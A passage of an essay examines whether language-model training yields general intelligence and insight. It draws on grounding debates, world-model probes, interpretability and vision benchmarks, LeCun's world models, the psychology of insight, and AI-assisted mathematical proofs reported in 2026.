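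Later tests went against Riley's conclusion. Like the number puzzles that S.A. and G.S. solved, the ARC puzzles require inferring a rule from a few examples. People don't need the language network for this kind of reasoning, yet GPT-6.2 solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-2. Williams reported that Claude also helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which is even harder to describe as mere communication. These models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so text alone might not have been enough, but companies started with a model of language and ended up with a system that solves very hard problems.

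In a reply to his critics, Riley appealed to what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, meaning things we know how to do but cannot easily explain, such as riding a bicycle. This argument is more promising because it concerns what text leaves out. It may well apply to physical skills, and perhaps to some kinds of judgement that experts rarely write down. It is much less convincing for logic and mathematics, where people have written out their reasoning in detail for more than two thousand years.

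## What a machine gains from training on language

How much a language model can learn from text depends on how much human thought people have written down and how much of it the model has to work out to predict the next word. A single sentence is enough to show that prediction can require more than grammar.

### Predicting one sentence

Suppose a network reads a sentence it has never seen: "Ana had six eggs, used two in a cake and threw the remaining four at the house of the man who had cheated her, where they broke."

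The network has to subtract to predict "four" after "the remaining", because any number would be grammatical there. Both "helped" and "cheated" are grammatical after "the man who had", so the network needs information about why people throw eggs at houses to predict "cheated". It also needs information about eggshells and walls to predict "broke" rather than "bounced" after "where they", since both are grammatical.

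Training favours a network that predicts these words correctly. A network that has learned only grammar and spreads its probability evenly over 20 number words receives a penalty of −log(1/20), or about 3.0, on "four". A network that can subtract might give "four" a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of about 0.1.

However, very few words in ordinary text depend on subtraction. If one word in 10,000 does, learning to subtract reduces the average penalty by only about 0.0003. Grammar affects almost every word, so a network gains much more by learning grammar first. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021), Yian Zhang and colleagues found that their networks learned most of the grammar they were tested on from 10 million to 100 million words, but needed far more text to acquire common-sense knowledge.

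A network can also predict the right answer without doing the arithmetic. "Six", "two" and "four" often appear together in sums, so the network might produce "four" by association. This shortcut would fail if Ana had 417 eggs and used 138. Training a network to predict text therefore encourages it to learn real arithmetic but doesn't guarantee that it will, so researchers have to test which method it has learned.

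### The claim that language is "AGI-complete"

In computer science, a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it could be used to solve every other problem in the class. Blaise Agüera y Arcas applies this idea to language, which he calls "AGI-complete". According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas means that a system that has mastered language gains much broader abilities, because people can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things.

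Agüera y Arcas did not at first expect next-word prediction to lead to general intelligence. His team at Google worked on it for a phone keyboard in 2015, and he later told MIT's Poggio Lab that he knew of nobody at the time who expected that result. He changed his mind in 2021 after long conversations with LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. It could write short, working code functions that were not in its training data, explain why a joke was funny, and apply a concept he had just defined. In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) goes further and proposes that prediction and intelligence are equivalent.

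In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the time already qualified as artificial general intelligence. They compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many limitations. The chatbots could handle many topics, tasks, languages and types of input, and they could learn a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. One such task in the essay is to find "equiantonyms", a made-up term for opposites with the same number of letters. Earlier AI systems could do only the tasks their designers had trained them for, whereas a chatbot could attempt any task a user could describe.

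Being able to attempt a task does not mean being able to do it. A person can understand what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis must establish without knowing how to find one. The claim is more plausible if mastering language means predicting *all* text well, including the next line of an unwritten proof. But then mastering language already includes mastering mathematics, and no real system has mastered language in this sense. It is more useful to ask how much a machine can do with imperfect mastery. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed competence only at information tasks that people can pose in words and whose results they can measure, which excludes plumbing and most childcare.

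Marcus (2023) replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* that AI has a long history of premature announcements. He recalled that Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. Vision was still far from solved in 2023, and it remains a weak point of systems that began with language.

### The octopus and the dictionary

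The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself.

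The octopus does well at small talk. When the islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can reply that this is a great idea, because it has seen similar replies to similar messages. Then a bear attacks, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. It has only words to learn from, and Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends by them, which usually concerns something outside language.

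Bender and Koller's argument is about what kind of evidence text is, so it isn't answered by the fact that an LLM has read far more than two people's messages, including a great deal about bears. A better reply is that the relations between words carry information about the relations between things. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that they could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's internal activity when it read the place's name. The model had never seen a map, but people write about nearby places in similar ways.

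The example of the bear is also out of date. In 2020 Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar cry for help, and its answer was useless. Current chatbots would give sensible advice, and Anthropic's models have produced complete designs for working electronic devices, which is harder than improving a catapult. The octopus was supposed to be exposed by its failure to help, so a machine that does help has passed that test, though someone could still say that it doesn't *mean* anything by its words.

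In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a related difficulty, the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary could look up words forever without learning what any of them refers to, because each definition leads only to more symbols. Harnad proposed connecting some basic words directly to perception and building the rest from them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

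Few words may need this connection. In 2016 Harnad and colleagues treated dictionaries as networks of words that define one another and calculated that about 1% of the words are enough to define all the others. If so, a modest amount of training on images could ground a system that learned mainly from text.

Experiments suggest that language models learn some kinds of meaning from text much better than others. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The ratings matched well on features such as how emotional a word is, less well on sensory features, and worst on features of bodily movement. Models that had also learned from images did better on visual features. Grounding therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and text-only models lack roughly what Harnad would expect them to lack.

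### A board inside a network

If predicting text can teach a network about the world, researchers should be able to find what it has learned. A clear early demonstration used the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a grid and flip their opponent's. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the type used in LLMs to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, such as "F5, D6, C3". They did not give the network the rules or any information that the game is played on a two-dimensional board.

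After training on 20 million random games, the network predicted legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%. It did almost as well on openings that the researchers had removed from its training data, so it had not simply memorised games. Li's team then trained a second, much smaller network to classify each square as empty, black or white from the first network's internal activity. The second network's error rate was about 2%.

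This did not show that the first network *used* the board, so the researchers changed the network's internal activity to represent a disc of the other colour on one square, while keeping the list of moves the same. The network's predictions switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have reached that position. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the internal board was simpler than it had first seemed. The network recorded each disc as "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, rather than as black or white.

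Othello is a small game with exact rules, and later work found that a network can predict well even when its internal model is wrong. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but its answers implied a street map with impossible roads that crossed over others. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. In 2025 Vafa's group trained another network on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces involved, it did not recover Newton's law of gravity.

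Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that anyone who denies that LLMs have world models is "just in denial", and the Othello result supports him at least for simple cases. He also accepts that the important question is how well a model generalises. By this standard, the taxi network had something between a list of remembered routes and a map. A network seems to learn a deeper model when shallow methods make many errors, and on the taxi rides they evidently made too few.

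### Do language and reasoning separate inside a model?

People can lose language and still reason, because the two abilities rely mostly on different parts of the brain. To learn whether LLMs have a similar division, researchers can disable parts of a model and see which abilities it loses.

In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues found units in 18 LLMs that respond selectively to language, using the neuroscientists' method of comparing responses to sentences and to strings of nonsense words. Switching off a small share of these units severely damaged the models' linguistic ability, while switching off the same number of random units did not. A similar search found units that specialise in difficult problem-solving or in understanding other minds in some models but not in others. So training can produce a division like the brain's, but does not do so reliably.

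*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares damaged models with stroke patients. The researchers added random noise to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model, one layer at a time, and gave it two of the tests that the patients had taken, naming pictures and completing sentences. Both the model and the patients sometimes made errors such as "goat" for a sheep. Using data from about 200 patients on each test, the researchers had already worked out a formula linking the kinds of error patients tend to make to the parts of the brain that are damaged. They applied this formula to the model's errors to predict where a person who made them would have brain damage.

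The predictions matched the scans of patients with similar errors better than those of randomly chosen patients in 67% of cases for picture naming and 68% for sentence completion, compared with 50% expected by chance. The match is real but modest, and it concerns how language breaks down. Neither test involves much reasoning, so the study cannot show whether reasoning would have survived. Two of the researchers have a stake in companies that hold patents on the method.

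The closest evidence on reasoning comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Its researchers looked for patterns of activity inside Claude that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full technical paper, explains how. An LLM processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, h. For layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

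$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

For a given layer of the model, J is the average effect that a small change at one position has on the final layer, at the same position or a later one, over 1,000 passages of text. Combining J with the model's last step, which turns numbers into words, produces a list of words that the model is disposed to say. Anthropic calls the set of patterns that correspond to these words the J-space.

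The J-space often contains words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers "8", and "spider" appears in its J-space along the way. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". Its answer depended on an intermediate step that it had not written down.

The researchers then removed the ten most active J-space patterns at each point in the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent and could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical, find an answer in a passage, and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But in the heaviest version of the removal, its accuracy on problems that required several unwritten steps fell almost to zero. Its performance in mathematics fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text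 then held the intermediate results.

This resembles one half of the double dissociation in people, since a brain injury can also leave someone fluent but bad at reasoning. The experiment did not produce the other half, a model that reasons well without language. The division also differs from the brain's, because removing the J-space damaged translation and sonnet writing, which are linguistic tasks. Claude lost the ability to combine information flexibly, whatever the subject. The paper also reports no evidence of clearly separate modules outside the J-space, so Agüera y Arcas's view that LLMs do not cleanly separate language from reasoning still looks roughly right.

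Claude's silent reasoning appears to use representations connected to words, whereas people with severe aphasia can find a rule that they cannot state. Part of this contrast could come from the method used to study Claude, which searches only for patterns linked to words. Anthropic found the J-space in the pretrained model, before it was trained as an assistant. Learning to predict the next token was therefore enough to produce the J-space, which the model uses to reason, but not necessarily enough to make it reason well.

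### What else the leading systems learn from

Every leading system in late 2026 learns from more than prose. Developers also use large amounts of computer code, along with images and often audio or video. They then train the model by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and give it tools for running programs, searching for facts or checking proofs.

Code, images, reinforcement learning and proof checkers could each explain part of a system's success. Code contains long chains of exact steps, and a program either runs or fails. Images connect words to what they describe. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers that no person has written down, and a proof checker catches mistakes that the model would otherwise build on. The achievements of these systems are therefore evidence that language can be the core of a very capable machine, but not that language alone is enough.

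To separate the two claims, researchers could train the same network in four ways, with the same total computation:

| Version | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prose only | Books, articles and conversation | No |
| Prose and practice | Books, articles and conversation | Yes |
| Full mixture | Prose, code, images and video | Yes |
| Wordless | Images, video and recorded actions | Yes |

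If the prose-only version matched the full mixture on a wide range of new problems, language alone would be enough. If only the version with practice matched it, machines would need to learn from their own attempts but not from images or code. If the wordless version did as well as the others, language would not be necessary. The tests would have to include tasks without written instructions, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, or the wordless version would fail simply because it couldn't read the instructions. Companies have little commercial motive to run this experiment at full scale, since three of the four versions would probably be worse products.

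In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model pretrained on text, including code, and applied reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Its score on AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. The model's training included no images, so strong mathematics does not require vision. The gain also suggests that text prediction alone had left much of the model's potential unused.

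Researchers disagree about how much of the ability models had before reinforcement learning. Later in 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved as many problems or more when given enough attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made the models better at choosing methods they already had. However, the study used fairly small models and short training, and it seems very unlikely that a purely pretrained model could have produced the mathematics that models produced in 2026 by guessing repeatedly.

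In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without any language, but it could do nothing else. By contrast, text gave LLMs enough breadth for practice to improve them at many things at once.

### Easy questions about pictures

If a machine's abilities come mainly from language, it should be weakest where people rely on something else. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

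The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when the researchers required a model to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each. The table gives this stricter score for two categories.

| Model | Single try, all questions | Consistent success: mathematics and procedures | Consistent success: vision |
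|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

Across all 18 models, mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. This is partly because 58% of the questions included an image, but other results also suggest that the models are weak at vision. Human volunteers did best on visual questions and worst on mathematics and procedures, while the order was reversed for the models. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions on visual tasks that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses in models.

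Longer reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the model's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistent success fell by 42 percentage points on mathematics and procedures but by only 3 on vision. If a model misreads where an arrow points, reasoning in words from that misreading does not correct it.

These results do not mean that the models see worse than people overall, because the researchers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong and then discarded those that too many people failed. Even with this advantage, the volunteers averaged only 91% on the original versions of the questions, less than the best models scored on a single try. Nobody tested whether the volunteers would be right 16 times in a row.

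The weakness is also shrinking quickly. Consistent success on vision rose by 16 points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released by November. Whatever OpenAI changed, the newer model is still built around language.

### Bodies, memory and a child's vocabulary

Physical skill is harder to get from text. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by further training a model that had learned from web text and images, this time on recordings of a robot arm with its movements written as tokens. On objects and settings missing from the robot recordings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier system without the web training. When told to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur. But the web training taught it no new kinds of movement, so it could make only those in the robot recordings.

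Learning after deployment is another gap. Scientific American describes Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test" of whether a machine could go through university as a student does. The LLMs of 2024 failed it. Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that researchers had once hoped to solve the memory problem by giving models more text to work with at a time. Models can now work with roughly the length of *The Lord of the Rings* at once, far more than a person can hold in mind, but he no longer thinks this amounts to long-term memory. Models can lose track of which instructions are still in force, because nothing in the text they are given fades.

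Models also need far more words than children do. Children learn their language from fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as much. Models probably don't need most of that text to learn grammar. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers compete to train models on at most 100 million words. On the contest's tests, which mostly concern language, the 2023 winners outperformed some models trained on trillions of words.

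Comparing children and LLMs by word count alone somewhat exaggerates the LLM's inefficiency. A child also learns by seeing, touching and experimenting, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. An LLM also learns more than a child who has heard 100 million words, including law, medicine and 50 languages. But people who learn a profession read far less than an LLM is trained on, so the LLM is still less efficient.

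### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun thinks these weaknesses have a common cause, which is that text contains too little information about the physical world. He made a rough calculation in 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry some 20 million bytes a second, so

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 2 \times 10^{7} \text{ bytes per second} \approx 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

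An LLM trained on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each has received 2 × 10^13 bytes, about a fiftieth of LeCun's first estimate of what a child receives through the optic nerve. He later used a lower rate for the optic nerve, which reduces the child's total to about 10^14 bytes, close to the size of the largest text collections.

The number of bytes a person takes in is a poor measure of what they can learn. Much of what reaches the eye barely changes from one second to the next, while a textbook condenses centuries of observation. Children born blind miss nearly all visual data and still grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, though they can hear, touch and act. This suggests that vision is not essential, but LeCun's broader point that a mind needs to interact with the world may still be right.

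LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It learns from video by predicting a summary of what comes next instead of every pixel:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert\, P(E(x), a) - E(y) \,\rVert$$

E is a network that summarizes a scene as a list of numbers, x is the present scene and y is a later one. P predicts the summary of y from the summary of x and, for a robot, from an action a. The system can then plan by predicting the results of different actions and choosing those that lead closest to a goal. Designers have to prevent a trivial solution in which E gives every scene the same summary and every prediction is perfect.

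In June 2025 LeCun's team at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which had learned from more than a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. It controlled robot arms in laboratories where it had not been trained, and could pick up and move unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts. This result supports LeCun's view that watching the world teaches useful physics, since RT-2 and similar systems need far more robot data. But the tasks were short, people had to specify the goals with pictures, and the system was sensitive to the camera's position. The team connected it to a language model to have it answer questions about videos.

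LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence to develop the approach. In March 2026 he and colleagues published LeWorldModel, a JEPA that learns directly from pixels, plans quickly in simple simulated tasks, and is small enough to train on a single graphics card. This is progress toward making such systems practical, but it does not yet test whether they can become generally intelligent.

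Generative models have done better with video than LeCun's criticism would suggest. In August 2025, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 could generate a scene for a user to walk through in real time. The scene, including the positions of objects, stayed consistent for several minutes, even though Genie 3 was producing the images that LeCun thinks an intelligent system should not waste effort on.

The best evidence for LeCun's approach comes from robotics, where language models are weakest. Nobody has shown that a world model without language can write a program, discuss a contract or prove a theorem, but language models already do all three. Developers could combine the two by having a language model use a world model to predict the results of physical actions, much as language models now use proof checkers.

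## Insight in people and in machines

Many people who accept that a language model can reason still doubt that it can have an insight. If they are right, a machine could replicate language and step-by-step reasoning but still lack something that human discoveries depend on. Psychologists define "insight" as solving a problem by seeing it in a new way, often suddenly, rather than by working through it steadily. In the textbook case, the solver tries the obvious approaches and reaches an impasse. Then she restructures the problem, meaning she starts to represent it differently. The solution comes suddenly, and she feels certain it is right.

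### A puzzle with dominoes

Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corner squares off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares. If each domino covers two neighbouring squares, can 31 dominoes cover the board?

Most people begin by trying arrangements. Every attempt fails, but there are far too many arrangements to check, so the failures don't settle the question. The solution comes from thinking about colours instead of positions. A domino always covers one black square and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, which no arrangement of dominoes can cover.

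Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied people solving this puzzle in *In Search of Insight* (1990). One participant spent 18 hours on it and filled 61 pages of a notebook. People solved it sooner when the squares carried the words "bread" and "butter" than when they were blank, because the words drew attention to the pairing. Kaplan and Simon concluded that insight is a search, like other problem-solving, but among ways of representing the problem. If so, a machine needs no special faculty for insight, but it must be able to find new representations and recognise a promising one.

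### The moments before a solution

In 1987 Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe tested whether solving an insight puzzle feels different from solving other problems. A typical puzzle asks when a lake is half covered by water lilies, if they double in area every day and cover the whole lake after 60 days. The answer is day 59, though many people first think of day 30. Every 15 seconds, volunteers rated how close they felt to a solution. Their ratings rose steadily on algebra problems but stayed low on insight puzzles until just before the answer. They could also predict fairly well which algebra problems they would solve, but not which insight puzzles.

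The ratings show that people could not tell they were getting closer. Their brains might still have been making progress, and recordings give some support to this. In 2004 Mark Jung-Beeman and colleagues gave volunteers three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and asked for a word that goes with all of them ("apple"). The volunteers reported whether each answer came as an insight. When it did, brain scans showed more activity in part of the right temporal lobe. Electrodes on the scalp also picked up a burst of fast electrical activity over the same region about a third of a second before the volunteer pressed a button to signal a solution.

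In *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity* (2025), Maxi Becker, Tobias Sommer and Roberto Cabeza used brain imaging to look for the restructuring itself. They showed people black-and-white pictures with so much detail removed that the objects were hard to recognise, and compared patterns of brain activity just before and just after recognition. When people reported a stronger insight, the patterns in visual areas changed more, and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, were more active. People also remembered those solutions better days later. Recognising a picture is much simpler than proving a theorem, so this brain activity may not be typical of scientific discovery.

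The feeling of certainty is informative but fallible. In a 2016 study of word puzzles like Jung-Beeman's, Carola Salvi and colleagues found that people were right 94% of the time when an answer came as an insight and 78% of the time when they had worked it out in steps. But in 2020 Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues scrambled one word in a factual claim and found that people were more inclined to believe the claim when they solved the anagram with an "aha", even if the claim was false.

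### One word for three things

"Insight" can therefore mean the feeling of "aha", a change of representation, or a valuable new idea. These often occur together, but each can occur without the others. Someone who solves the domino puzzle has the feeling and changes her representation of the problem, but the idea is new only to her. Laukkonen's volunteers had the feeling without learning anything about the claim. A mathematician can reach an important new result through a long calculation, without a sudden "aha".

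A machine that lacked only the feeling of insight could still match human scientists at making discoveries. If machines could not change representations or produce new ideas, that would be a much more serious problem for the claim that they can match human intelligence.

### Sudden changes in simple networks

*Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) shows that sudden insight can occur in neural networks even though they adjust their weights in small steps. The researchers asked 99 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, which was sometimes very difficult. Partway through, the colour of the dots began to indicate the right answer, but nobody told the participants. A little over half of them noticed, and their accuracy on the hardest trials then jumped.

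The researchers gave the same task to 99 very small networks, and about half of those also switched abruptly, after delays that varied from one network to another. In simplified form, each network decided by calculating

$$y = g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + \text{noise}$$

Here x_m is the motion of the dots and x_c is their colour. The weights w hold what the network has learned about each, and the gates g control how much of that affects the answer. Training also pushed the gates towards zero unless they were useful, so a network could learn something about colour before colour noticeably affected its answers.

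The jump occurs because the influence of colour is the gate multiplied by the weight. Raising both by 0.1 increases their product by 0.03 if they start at 0.1, but by 0.19 if they start at 0.9. Learning therefore speeds up as the gate and weight grow, so a gradual process can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Human insight may work differently, but since these networks also change suddenly, suddenness is not evidence of a process that machines lack.

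Larger changes in representation also occur during training. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that was learning to add numbers in a circle, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. It first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply. By then the network represented numbers as angles and added them by combining rotations. The researchers found that this method had developed gradually, starting well before the accuracy improved.

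Both experiments concern learning over thousands of examples. A person can restructure a single problem in minutes, so a closer comparison is with a trained model working on one problem.

### "Aha" in a model's reasoning

When DeepSeek described its reinforcement learning experiment in January 2025, it reported an "aha moment" in the model, called R1-Zero. The model was working on this equation, where a is greater than 1:

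$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

After squaring both sides twice and rearranging the result, the model wrote: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had learned to reconsider its approach without anyone teaching it to.

The equation does have a solution that requires restructuring. Squaring twice gives a fourth-degree equation in x, which is awkward to solve. But the same equation is only quadratic in a:

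$$a^2 - (2x^2 + 1)a + (x^4 - x) = 0$$

If the solver treats a as the unknown, the equation splits into a = x² + x + 1 and a = x² − x. Only the first gives a valid answer when a is greater than 1. If a is 7, for example, x is 2. Exchanging the roles of a and x really changes how the problem is represented. In the excerpt that DeepSeek published, the model instead announces an "aha", returns to the original equation, and repeats its first step of squaring both sides.

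Later studies found the same problem more widely. In February 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues reported that several models already wrote such phrases before any reinforcement learning, and that the reflection often failed to improve the answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), by Liv d'Aliberti and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, examined more than a million passages of reasoning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Real changes of approach partway through were rare, did not become more common with training, and seldom made the answer more accurate. But telling a model to reconsider did help when it was very uncertain.

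These results show that the word "aha" is poor evidence that a model has changed its approach. People write "aha" and "wait" when they reconsider something, and a model trained on their writing can learn to use these words without reconsidering anything. Researchers have to look at what the model does next or what it eventually produces. The models tested were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the results do not show that current models rarely change approach.

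### The challenge of 2025

In February 2025 Cole Wyeth, a researcher in AI theory, argued on the forum LessWrong that LLMs "have never done anything important". He wrote that they had read more than any person could, yet had made no new connections in any science. He considered this a crucial test, because a person who knew so much would surely have made some. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another LessWrong writer, doubted that LLMs could create new concepts as human scientists do. He thought most of their apparent intelligence came from concepts that people had already worked out and written down.

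This was a reasonable challenge at the time. That month Google announced that its AI co-scientist had proposed an unpublished hypothesis about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same hypothesis. But New Scientist pointed out that the system had received one of the team's earlier papers, which already contained a key part of the answer.

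Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported in April that none of AI's results was yet a world-beating breakthrough, although some were good enough for professional journals. The first historically significant result came on 20 May, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, the kind of connection that Wyeth had found missing. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

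An important result does not always require a new way of seeing the problem. In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time even without an outside force. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows one of the expected paths. It constructs an approximate solution numerically and then shows that an exact one exists nearby. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of restructuring than the proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

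### A new code for unique games

A unique game is a set of variables with rules that link them in pairs, so that the value of one variable in a pair determines the value of the other. Suppose x, y and z can each be 0, 1 or 2, and adding 1 to 2 gives 0. The rules are y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and z = x + 1. If x is 0, the first two rules make y 1 and z 2, but the third requires z to be 1. No choice of values satisfies more than two of the three rules.

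When all the rules of a game can hold at once, a computer can easily find the solution by picking a value for one variable and following the rules. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the task becomes extremely hard if even a few rules have to fail. Specifically, he conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which 99% of the rules can hold from games in which at most 1% can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximations than the standard ones is also NP-hard.

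Researchers prove statements like this by translating a problem they know is hard into a game. They usually encode each value as a longer string with enough repetition to reveal errors. The standard "long code" records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the value. With three possible values there are eight such questions, and with 20 there are more than a million. The game includes a noise test, which compares the answers to slightly different questions. Much of the difficulty is finding a code that makes the translation work.

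OpenAI released its proof of the conjecture on 6 October. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", using a recursive construction. The code differs from both the long code and its later replacement, the short code. This is literally a change of representation, and it settled a question that specialists had failed to answer for 24 years. Moshkovitz still suspects that a proof exists using a more natural code.

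People contributed the conjecture and the earlier work that the proof builds on, but they seem to have played only a small part in finding the proof itself. *OpenAI Math Collection*, a catalogue of the October papers, attributes them to an unreleased internal model. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that most of the October results came from a single prompt, though it does not specify whether this proof did.

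Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that on 11 September Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of OpenAI's proof. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), Minzer had worked on related problems for seven years, and he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page paper three days later. They had proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, also by constructing a new code. If their construction counts as an insight, it is hard to see why the AI's should not, except that a machine produced it.

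### A chain of theta lifts

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how irregularly prime numbers occur. According to the hypothesis, every zero is a complex number with real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. A zero with real part β adds a wave of size about x^β to a suitably weighted count of the primes up to x. When x is a trillion, a real part of 0.5 gives a wave of about a million, while 0.6 gives about 16 million.

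*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* divides the argument into three stages. The hardest shows that certain combinations of these prime counts stay below

$$x^{1/2 + 9\varepsilon}$$

throughout arbitrarily distant ranges of x, for ε as small as one likes. A zero with real part above 1/2 would eventually produce a wave too large for this limit, so the second stage rules out such zeros. The third uses a known symmetry. The zeros lie in mirror-image pairs around 1/2, so if none has a larger real part, none has a smaller one either.

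The main new idea is in the first stage, and it adapts a method from another setting. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a way to count the solutions of certain equations in finite number systems, for which a version of the Riemann hypothesis also holds. He constructed a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes m times at each of N solutions, then

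$$N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

If a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes ten times at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions. The method depends on these repeats. Mathematicians detect them by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. The proof replaces the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift takes the place of one more repeat. The chain has about √x lifts, or about a million when x is a trillion.

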